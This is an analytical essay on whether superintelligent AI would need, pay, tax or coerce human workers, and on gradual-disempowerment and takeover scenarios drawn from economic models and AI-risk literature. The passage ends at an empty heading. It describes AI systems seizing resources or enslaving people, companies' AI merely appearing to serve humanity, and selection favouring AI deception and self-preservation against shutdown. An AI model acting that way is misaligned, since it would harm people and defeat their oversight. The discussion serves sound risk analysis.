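*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which humans and AI systems pass a fixed amount of money around. Each always spends the same fractions of its money on the same sellers and tries to get the most benefit per round in the very long run.

One version has two powerful AI systems and two humans. The AI systems buy only from themselves and each other, because they get more for their money that way, so humans never get back the money they spend on AI. A human who spends 10% of her money on AI in every round has less than half left after seven rounds and less than a tenth after 22. In every equilibrium, therefore, the humans trade only among themselves and get no benefit from the AI systems.

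This result assumes that an AI always gives every buyer more per dollar than a human does. Cai and colleagues fix the benefit of a dollar in advance, so a human can never win a customer by cutting her price, as she can in the errands example by charging 4 cents instead of the AI's 5. Their result therefore does not refute comparative advantage, which their model excludes by assumption.

It still fairly describes people who can't sell anything for enough to live on. They could buy from AI only until their savings ran out. After that they could support one another much as people did before AI, but again only if they had land.

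### Human teams and human bodies

Before AI outperforms the best humans at everything, people may keep an advantage by combining their skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse scores. Its measure of competence gives more weight to the weaker skill, so each person alone scores only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. An AI that scored 4 at each skill would be much more competent than any of them individually but less competent than the team.

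AI systems are also still poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, partly because they lost information when one agent handed work to another. Superintelligence would end both of these human advantages.

Human physical labour could remain useful for longer. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. Luna still needs people to stock its shelves. But Korinek and Suh think progress in robotics will probably affect skilled manual work much as AI affects office work.

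A robot can replace a human worker if it gets the same result for less money, even if it isn't as good at the job. Suppose a delivery robot costs $30,000, lasts for 20,000 working hours and needs 50 cents an hour for power and repairs. That comes to $2 an hour. If the robot works at half the speed of a human courier, the courier has to accept less than $4 an hour to compete.

Even a superintelligence would need time to build enough robots to replace human workers. The world now makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If factories produced robots at that rate, and each robot worked three human shifts a day, it would take about 13 years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. It could take less time if robots built more robot factories, or more if materials were scarce or permits slow. I expect human physical labour would stay valuable for roughly a decade or two after AI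 no longer needed human minds, though the period could be much shorter or longer.

Manual workers might do well in those years. With almost unlimited planning and too little manual labour, their wages would be high, for the same reason that wages rise in the early stages of Korinek and Suh's model. But a powerful AI would also have the most reason to compel the workers it badly needed.

### Energy and materials

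Human labour could also last if people needed fewer scarce resources than machines. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent firms competing for growth with hardly any political restraint. He thinks they might well stop using human labour, but that scarce resources could reverse this. The human body consists of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines depend on minerals that are running out. For work that needs no great strength or intelligence, firms might therefore use either people or machines, depending on which needed less energy. Billions of people would also already be available.

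The energy comparison is less favourable to people once food production and working hours are counted. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses only about 100 watts. But crops usually store 1% or less of the sunlight they receive as food, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so the land that feeds one worker could power machines that use around 2,000 watts. A person also uses energy all day but works for perhaps eight hours. Barnett argues that an AI that never tired or lost concentration would get more done than a human with the same amount of energy.

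Pueyo's argument about materials is the stronger half of his case. He accepts that a superintelligence might learn to recycle scarce metals or build machines from common ones. If it failed, human work could stay competitive indefinitely, and might become more competitive as the best ores ran out. Nobody can say when that would happen, and I think it is less likely than a technical solution, because a superintelligence would be able to look for substitutes and would have a strong reason to find them.

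Human work continues in Pueyo's scenario, but at lower pay than in any of the others. He expects wages to drop to the minimum that people need to survive and work. He also expects firms to use advertising and company loyalty to make people addicted to consumption and work, so they might not want to leave. The firms eventually have no human owners, and they pursue growth that benefits nobody. This scenario is speculative, but it comes closer than any of the wage models to humans serving artificial persons.

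### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Governments can preserve human jobs by forbidding machines to do them. The law still requires human pilots on passenger jets, although software does most of the flying. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to reserve for humans "nostalgic jobs", and their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do every job.

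This protection sacrifices more output over time. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth in their 20-year scenario. It doesn't need to intervene until year 14. After that, wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. A country that accepted this would fall far behind one that didn't, and Delaware's worry about losing company registrations to Texas and Nevada suggests that even much smaller losses concern governments.

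People might also come to prefer AI to human workers. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting human judges send people to prison.

A legal requirement for a human does not always create a job. Even if Delaware required every AI-run company to have a human member, that person would not have to do any work. Ohio's proposed ban on AI executives would protect more jobs.

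Such laws could last for generations where voters want them and can enforce them. They would be much less useful in a post-human order, because people who had lost political power could no longer keep the laws in force.

### Customers who want a human

Some customers may want a human even if a machine does the job better. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economist Alex Imas calls this kind of work the "relational sector" and suggests that it might stay scarce. Even if a robot could cut hair perfectly, some people would still rather chat with a barber.

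Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers is as strong as they think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for want of "the human touch". I think he is largely right about medicine. His argument works less well for sport, because a robot that outran every sprinter would be in a different event and wouldn't make the Olympic final less interesting. But a few athletes can entertain millions, so sport will never employ many people.

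A taste for human company could outlast every technical advantage people have over machines, since better machines would not by themselves remove it. That taste could give an artificial person a lasting reason to employ people. For example, an AI-controlled business might hire human barbers because its human customers insisted on them, and those barbers would then be working for the AI's purposes.

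But the customers would need money. If they earned it only by cutting one another's hair, the company would take a small profit from every haircut. Unless it spent that profit on human work, the money would drain away, as it does in Cai and colleagues' model. The barbers would keep their jobs only as long as their customers had other income, such as dividends or public support.

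## When would a powerful AI force people to work?

A strong enough employer can force people to work instead of paying them. For most of history, most labour depended on force or the threat of it, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. A superintelligence could have far more force available than any slave owner did. But force has drawbacks, and a superintelligence could profit from people in other ways, or from the land they live on.

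In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies theories about predatory rulers to this problem. He assumes the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants ever more resources. In his example, it wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and he says the same logic applies if it wants human labour. He then removes people's defences from the example one at a time.

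### While people can still punish the AI

Suppose an AI wants zinc that people own, and a government can still fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. Stealing the zinc is worth 100 to the AI, buying it is worth 30, and stealing it and being punished leaves the AI 50 worse off. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. But people will punish a theft only if the theft hurts them more than punishing the AI would. If the theft leaves them 20 worse off and cutting off the AI would leave them 60 worse off, they won't punish it, and an AI that can work this out will steal the zinc.

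Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, some of which societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive. The comparison is less comforting with a superintelligence, because it could keep each theft just too small to be worth punishing. Punishing the AI also becomes harder as people come to depend on it, much as steam power became harder to give up in Butler's *Erewhon*.

### Fleeing to a rival

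An AI might be too strong for any government to punish but have equally strong rivals that rule other territories. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less, and they never come back. So it may prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". He credits the logic to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people choose between local governments by moving.

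People benefit only if a rival AI takes less and lets them in. Thompson accepts that the AIs might collude, which would leave people with nowhere to go.

### A ruler without rivals

Thompson draws on Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) to argue that even an AI with no rivals would have a reason for restraint. Olson compared rulers to bandits. Roving bandits take everything, so people stop investing and producing, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking a regular share. Such a ruler has an encompassing interest in what its subjects produce, because it loses income when they produce less. Olson and Martin McGuire worked out the mathematics in 1996.

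Suppose that seizing everything brings the AI 100 this year. People then see little point in producing more than they need, so seizing brings only 10 in each later year. A tax brings 40 every year. Call these amounts S, s and T. The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it places today on an income of 1 next year. Taxing forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and seizing everything forever is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

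δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side, 60, is the AI's immediate gain from seizing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the discount factor, δ, multiplied by 90, the fall in output that seizure causes. The AI therefore taxes if δ is at least two-thirds.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Taxing |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | Either |
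| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Seizing |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its behavior also depends on how long it expects to rule. Olson found that an autocrat who expects a short reign can gain by confiscating assets. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 sees a 30% chance each year that a newer AI will overthrow it. Income next year is then worth only 63% as much to it as income now, so it seizes everything.

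Human dictators are poor evidence for Olson's theory. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that he treats a settled ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. A paperclip-making AI might fit the theory better, since it would want only zinc from people. An AI with other goals might not care how much people produced.

### Taxation, slavery and short-sighted AI

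People who cannot escape a tax are not necessarily in service. If they decide for themselves how to mine their zinc, nobody else directs their work.

Thompson treats slavery as a variant of the same arrangement, in which the AI owns what people produce and doesn't pay them the market rate for it. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output in the long run, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". But Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on coercion suggests that some cruelty is profitable, and self-interest would not protect people from that.

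An all-powerful AI might also choose to limit its own power. Human rulers have sometimes done so to encourage their subjects to invest, and an AI could promise a fixed tax for the same reason. But nobody could enforce the promise, so people would have to trust that the AI would always find it profitable to keep it.

To make AI safer, some researchers want to build systems that care only about the near future, because these should have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson also warns that this could backfire, since a powerful AI that ignores the future would seize everything. Both could be right, because his warning applies to an AI that already has overwhelming power, whereas the researchers hope to prevent AI from seeking that power in the first place.

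### Refusing to produce

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs are competing for the same people's goods. It has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay people in advance to produce zinc.

Suppose the trade would be worth 50 to the AI if it got the zinc immediately, and ignoring people would be worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if waiting for delivery reduces the trade's value by no more than 40%. If it is less patient than that, it ignores people, who go on living at subsistence level.

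The idea comes from *Trading With Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Middlemen there were strong enough to plunder the producers they traded with. Producers used credit to make trade more attractive than plunder, and demanded tribute from travelling traders to compensate for the risk.

Oddly, people do better in Thompson's bleakest case than under the AI that taxes them. By the model's payoffs, payment in advance leaves them as well off as ordinary trade does. This is because he allows them to refuse to produce, whereas they have no choices under the taxing AI. He also allows the AI only to trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. But people can bargain by refusing to work only if the AI can't compel them, and an AI with overwhelming force could order them to mine more zinc and punish anyone who refused.

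According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI or flee, and that the AI is short-sighted. But a patient AI could also ruin people if it had a better use for the resources that keep them alive.

### A better use for the land

In Thompson's model, the AI gets zinc only from people. He expects comparative advantage to make their work worth having. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose machines could use the same land and energy to produce 50 a year for the AI. That is more than a tax of 40 a year, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would get a total value of 500 instead of 400.

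Replacing people might have a large initial cost, such as 300 to clear the land and build the machines. The AI with a discount factor of 0.9 is then better off taxing people, because replacement brings it only 200 after costs. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, gets 4,000 from taxing and 4,700 from replacement. So patience can make an AI more willing to replace people, although it protects them in Thompson's model.

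Less productive machines would also put people at risk. Suppose they produce only 30 a year and cost nothing to install. The AI could seize everything this year and then install the machines, so its later income would be 30 a year instead of 10. It would then prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 0.86. If the machines produced 40 or more a year, the AI would seize everything no matter how patient it was.

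Something similar happened in sixteenth-century England, when landowners expanded sheep farming at the expense of crops and people. Sheep needed far fewer workers, so landowners displaced tenants they had no quarrel with. The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) cites Thomas More's complaint that sheep were devouring men.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still cause enormous harm, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase. But it is hard to see what they could pay with. If they owned something the AI wanted, such as land, the AI would no longer be indifferent to what they had and could simply take it.

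Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a misaligned AI would take the resources people depend on, and he called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to leave them their sunlight, even though Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to spare people merely because the universe is large. But it depends on the AI always having a use for more resources, and an AI with modest goals or a slight concern for people might leave them alone. Taking resources also requires energy and computing power that an AI might use better elsewhere, so it could ignore people for a time. If Yudkowsky is right, the eventual danger is extinction, because people would have nothing to offer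 that was worth the sunlight they used.

### Scarce workers and Russian serfdom

Economists such as Domar, Acemoglu and Wolitzky have also studied when human employers use force. Their work is about people, so applying it to AI is an inference.

Russian peasants were free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs. According to Domar, the Russian state was fighting long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them land. The land was worth little without people to work it, and peasants were leaving central Russia for better soil along the Volga. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

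Domar argues that if good land is free, a peasant can farm it alone and keep nearly everything he produces. An employer would have to pay him at least as much, which would leave the employer almost no profit. So a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. If landowners want to live off other people's labour while land is plentiful, somebody has to stop the peasants from leaving.

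Russian serfdom is a problem for Thompson's market for theft, in which competition for workers is supposed to protect them. That competition gave smaller landowners a reason to demand serfdom, while the richest preferred free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection. Rival AIs that were short of workers might likewise agree to return anyone who fled.

Domar also explains that an owner would rather hire free workers when wages are low enough. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 70, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 (20 for food and 10 for guarding). The owner makes 30 from the free worker and 50 from the slave. If competition for jobs pushes the wage down to 35, the owner makes 65 from the free worker and has no reason to keep slaves.

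An AI would therefore have the strongest motive to force people to work while human labor was scarce and well paid, as manual labor might be until there were enough robots. Once wages had fallen close to subsistence, it would gain very little from enslaving people.

### Workers with somewhere else to go

Domar admits that his theory doesn't explain what happened after the Black Death. From 1348 the plague made workers scarce in England, yet serfdom did not return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain this by noting that scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages force, but also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, which discourages it.

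They suggest that the second effect was stronger in western Europe after the plague. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker cities for peasants to escape to, and western buyers wanted its grain, so a fall in population there led to more serfdom. The first effect also seems to have been stronger in Bohemia. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, analysed data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages there and found that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance.

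In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer pays for coercion in advance, for example by hiring guards, confiscating identity papers or influencing the courts. This makes running away less attractive, so the worker will accept lower pay. The employer pays the worker only when the work succeeds. Suppose coercion lets the employer cut the payment for a successful task by 10. It saves an average of 5 per task on someone who succeeds half the time, and 9 on someone who succeeds nine times out of ten. So coercion is worth more to an employer who demands a lot of effort, because effort makes success more likely.

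People with worse alternatives face more coercion because an employer can get them to work harder, which makes it more profitable to spend money on coercing them. Workers are also worse off under a more productive employer, because it gains more from their effort. This weakens Thompson's argument that self-interest would restrain a slave-owning AI. Coercion in this model increases effort, even though it always harms the worker more than it benefits the employer.

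An AI could probably make coercion much cheaper. Cameras and software could replace many guards, and workers could not bribe them or win their sympathy. In the model, cheaper coercion leads to more of it. But the model assumes that the employer cannot dictate how hard people work. If an AI could watch and control every movement, worse alternatives for workers would no longer lead to more coercion, though lower costs still would.

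Force works poorly for some jobs. If workers face more coercion as they become more useful to an employer, they have a reason not to learn its methods, and perhaps even to sabotage its equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this helps explain why coercion is common in work that needs effort and rare in work that needs care. An AI might therefore get more from forced miners than from forced nurses. The jobs most likely to survive because customers want a human would be among the hardest to fill by force.

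Employers can also deliberately make workers' alternatives worse. Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* studies 14 sugar-growing islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. It describes how plantation owners could lobby governments to evict and jail small farmers living on land they did not own. Without that land, people had fewer alternatives to plantation work. An AI that owned the land could evict such farmers itself.

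### When servitude would pay best

An AI interested only in its own gain would compare the possible uses of a person and of the resources that keep her alive. The table uses the figures from the slave owner example and adds invented values for machines. Neglect means leaving people alone on their land, which brings the AI nothing.

| Situation | Wages | Force | Machines | Neglect | Best for the AI |
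|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are scarce and machines are poor | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Force |
| The wage falls from 70 to 35 | 65 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Wages |
| Guarding costs 35 instead of 10 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0 | Wages |
| Machines improve | 30 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Machines |
| People produce less than they eat, and clearing the land costs too much | −10 | −25 | −5 | 0 | Neglect |

Forcing people to work would be a powerful AI's most profitable option only under narrow conditions. People must produce more than it costs to feed and guard them, but have good enough alternatives that hiring them would be expensive. Machines must not be able to make better use of the land and energy that people use. Directing people's work must bring in more than taxing them and letting them organise it themselves. Finally, the AI must be able to stop people from leaving, and nobody else must be strong enough to punish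 it.

These conditions could all hold for a while, for example if a superintelligence took control before it had enough robots, but probably not for very long. The AI would have to be powerful enough to overcome states and armies, yet unable to build machines that could do the work more cheaply. It would also have a strong motive to build them, particularly if its workers were inclined to sabotage.

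Servitude doesn't always require force, however. If an AI owned nearly all the land, housing and energy in the courier's region, it could pay her 35 and let her resign whenever she liked. Domar would call her a free worker, but she would still be in servitude in the broad sense. The AI would not need guards, and it would benefit even if workers were plentiful, as long as her work was worth more than her pay and more than a machine could produce with the same resources.

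Serfdom can last long after the shortage of workers that caused it. Even in the early nineteenth century, a Russian landowner's social position depended more on how many serfs he owned than on how much land. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not care about social position, so it would have no reason to keep the courier once a machine could do her work for less.

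## Could humans lose control without a takeover?

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary decisions by companies, governments and households might be enough. Each decision replaces a person with an AI system because the system is cheaper or better. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as these decisions add up. It doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do.

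### Why institutions have served people

The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence comes from the rarely noticed fact that none of these systems works without them. An economy that starves its workers produces less, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families can't rely on its soldiers. If AI does the work, this pressure to treat people well disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike doesn't threaten employers who don't need the workers.

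In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. So the economy still consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people do 95% of all spending and AI-run firms spend the other 5% on their own operations. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 15%, then after 40 years people spend more than three times as much as before, but their share of all spending has fallen to 19%.

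That might be tolerable if the supply of everything grew, but the supply of land doesn't. If people and AI firms spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, people's share of the land also falls from 95% to 19%. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute, with people struggling to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. The example assumes that the AI firms' spending benefits no human, which would be false if human shareholders kept a real claim on those firms.

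In culture, ideas have always needed human minds to spread. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so an idea might now spread because machines pass it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in another company's model. This is weak evidence that culture is escaping human control, because people fascinated by Sydney did much of the spreading and AI companies now usually suppress the character.

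States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public schooling and wider voting rights partly to governments' need for educated workers and willing armies. AI could supply the revenue, policing and paperwork, and would also replace the officials who might refuse an order.

### How one loss speeds the others

These systems may keep one another in check, for example if the state regulates the economy, but their influence on one another can also work against people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that replaces its staff with AI may have more profit to spend on lobbying and fewer employees who could object.

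Even a good remedy can move the problem elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread AI puts people out of work until they can't afford to survive. Government payments would prevent that. Suppose the courier loses her job and receives 500 a week from a government that taxes AI companies. She no longer helps fund the state and now depends on money it can threaten to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would depend on the state to protect them just as the state needed them less.

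This isn't a reason to refuse the courier the money. Pensioners already live on state payments, which governments are usually afraid to cut because pensioners vote and their children work and pay taxes. The safety of the courier's payments would depend largely on her political influence.

### Who would the machines sell to?

Companies need customers, but those customers could be other companies instead of people, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. Software and robots then replace everyone inside the company, which makes sense if the aim is profit. Next, an algorithm-run fund buys the company, which now makes batteries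 for trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. The economy keeps growing, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless".

In Alexander's simplest version, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the two could expand forever without a human customer.

He doubted this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some human, at least indirectly. A closed loop would therefore form only by accident or if somebody built one on purpose. Small accidents do happen. Two pricing programs once reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. But a loop that could sustain itself would also need mines, power stations and factories.

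Long supply chains worried him more. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each slightly misjudges the next one's purpose, the mine may end up serving no one. As a made-up example, if each link preserved 99% of the original purpose, only 37% would remain after a hundred links. Prices correct much of this today, since a company that makes the wrong thing loses the sale.

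*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a simpler answer to the question of who would buy what factories make if most people had no money at all. States want territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and a few very rich people might want to colonise Mars. Their demand could keep every factory busy. A very small group of humans would still control that economy. For machines to be the final customers, some AI systems would need both money and purposes of their own.

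*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a possible economy in which AI has displaced most people, leaving them with no economic power to bid for the survival of their own species. The machines' pollution and use of resources would then endanger people by default. The leading autonomous companies could prevent this by agreeing to provide something like social assistance, but they would need a reason to do so other than people's economic output.

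*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Today's AI companies sell to people and to firms that sell to people. If household incomes collapsed, the money for new data centres might run out before machines could support themselves by trading with one another. Governments could replace part of that money with military spending, but they would then have some say in what happened next.

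### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Several firms sell software that advises managers, and the managers find they can leave almost everything to it. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading mostly with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web.

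At first people do well. Workers leave with generous severance pay, and goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have switched to digital currencies and left no ordinary paper trail. Competition law doesn't help, because it targets harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure which it is, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

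Critch then varies the story so that AI replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step in automation, so correcting one company or one AI system wouldn't prevent it.

Competition can't produce this ending by itself, however. A company whose AI pursued its shareholders' interests could be fully automated, trade in the same web and work as efficiently as its rivals, and its profits would still go to people. In Critch's story, the companies have other goals, which emerged when developers trained the software to be productive and which nobody can read. If most companies' AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people wanted, the main remaining danger would be harm to outsiders, such as pollution. Governments have a mixed record on pollution, but they know how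 to tax and ban it. So this ending would happen only if developers failed at alignment and governments also failed at regulation.

### How AI's goals could drift

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) offers one reason why AI systems' goals might go wrong. In its story "Autonomous Economy", people begin by letting AI draft their emails and end up handing over whole departments. Companies make more copies of the systems that perform best. Systems that are charming or hard to remove also spread, so traits such as deception and self-preservation become more common, although nobody chose them. Meanwhile, people stop learning skills they no longer need, until they can no longer run things themselves. Some also become convinced that AI systems deserve rights, which rules out switching them off.

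Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Dogs are tamer than wolves because people bred them to be, and companies would likewise rather buy AI that follows instructions. The *Overview* replies that competition constrains what companies can choose. An AI that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may earn more. This is plausible for misconduct that owners can't see or don't mind, but less so for open disobedience, which costs them money.

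The loss of skills is easier to believe. Most people in cities already couldn't feed themselves without machines, and the treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* made the same point about steam power. But a technology people depend on has power over them only if nobody can control it.

### Robots as workers and voters

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which machines gain power through the law. Humanoid robots become common in 2027 and soon make up about 2% of the figures on big-city streets. People befriend them, and by 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether the robots are sentient. Some places grant them legal rights like those of humans. In 2030 unionised robots enter the job market as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators.

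Robots soon become most of the world's workers and consumers, and then most of its voters. Solar panels are more profitable than crops, so they spread over the farmland. Humans protest, but they no longer have the votes or the money to stop it. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them. Most of the rest starve within a few years.

The timetable is the weakest part of the argument. If factories made robots as fast as they now make motor vehicles, robots would take about 90 years to outnumber people, though they could outnumber the voters of one country much sooner. Software without bodies could multiply faster. A country that gave such software the vote would have to decide whether each copy of a program gets its own vote.

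Humans would also have to grant those votes. Four American states have banned AI personhood, and even legal persons such as companies don't normally get a vote. An earlier step in the story, in which human politicians win office by all but promising to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, seems more likely because it needs no change in the law. Voters could still remove these politicians, but if every serious candidate relied on similar advice, an election might change little.

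### Governments that live on AI

Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on what its people produce. Drago and Laine think AI could put ordinary governments in the same position.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. Schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, so the government collects more tax. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would get no such return on a school. They call this lack of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that seems to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals.

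In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe how many researchers have argued that states with oil are more likely to have autocratic rule, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. This correlation doesn't show that oil is the cause. Bad government may sometimes explain the dependence on oil, since oil provides most of the income in a country that produces little else.

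Oil states also differ widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from that decade on. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

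Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so a need for taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their own survival. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because AI could remove the threat, through automated surveillance and policing, as well as the need for taxes. A ruler with both oil and a loyal robot army would have less reason to spend on welfare as Oman did.

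Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. But it had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and an active press before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Many of the countries most likely to lead in AI are democracies, which is a reason for hope. Still, Norway's government needs Norwegians to be its soldiers, teachers and officials, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

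Unlike an oil field, which keeps its value with little effort from its owner, an AI company has to keep spending or a rival will overtake it. Competition could therefore pass much of the gain on to customers and leave governments with less easy revenue. But AI doesn't run out, and a state funded by AI might need fewer workers than an oil state, which still has to hire people to pump and guard the oil.

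Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets 75% of its revenue from oil. A rise in the corporate tax share towards the Saudi level would be a warning, though Norway shows that a high figure needn't mean people have lost control.

### Could voters stop it?

Voters in a democracy could tax AI, limit what it may decide or forbid it to own property, but they would have to notice the problem in time. Wages might not be an early sign, since in Korinek and Suh's model they can rise until shortly before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. The last measure seems especially useful, because it would reveal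 a loss of control even while people were still getting richer.

Limiting automation could be expensive for a country that acts alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries agree to limit automation but then break the agreement, because any country that cheats captures the others' markets. The following invented payoffs to one country show the problem.

| | The other country keeps its limits | The other country automates freely |
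|---|---|---|
| Keep limits | 80 | 40 |
| Automate freely | 110 | 60 |

Each country gains by automating whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 80. If a treaty could reliably detect cheating and impose a penalty worth 40, automating would bring a country only 70 if the other kept its limits and 20 if the other automated too. Both countries would then do better to keep their limits.

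Competition between countries doesn't always defeat regulation. Rich countries have kept minimum wages and bans on child labour for generations while trading with countries that had neither. But those rules cost a modest part of national income. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply than people, limits on automation could cost far more, and the more they cost, the more countries would be tempted to cheat.

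Voters might also not want to stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which AI builds houses faster and makes entertainment people love, and governments redistribute some of the wealth. By the time people see the danger, switching the systems off would make the economy collapse. In one version of the production web, governments could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them. If voters can prevent this at all, they probably have to act while life is still improving.

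### Honest AI advisers

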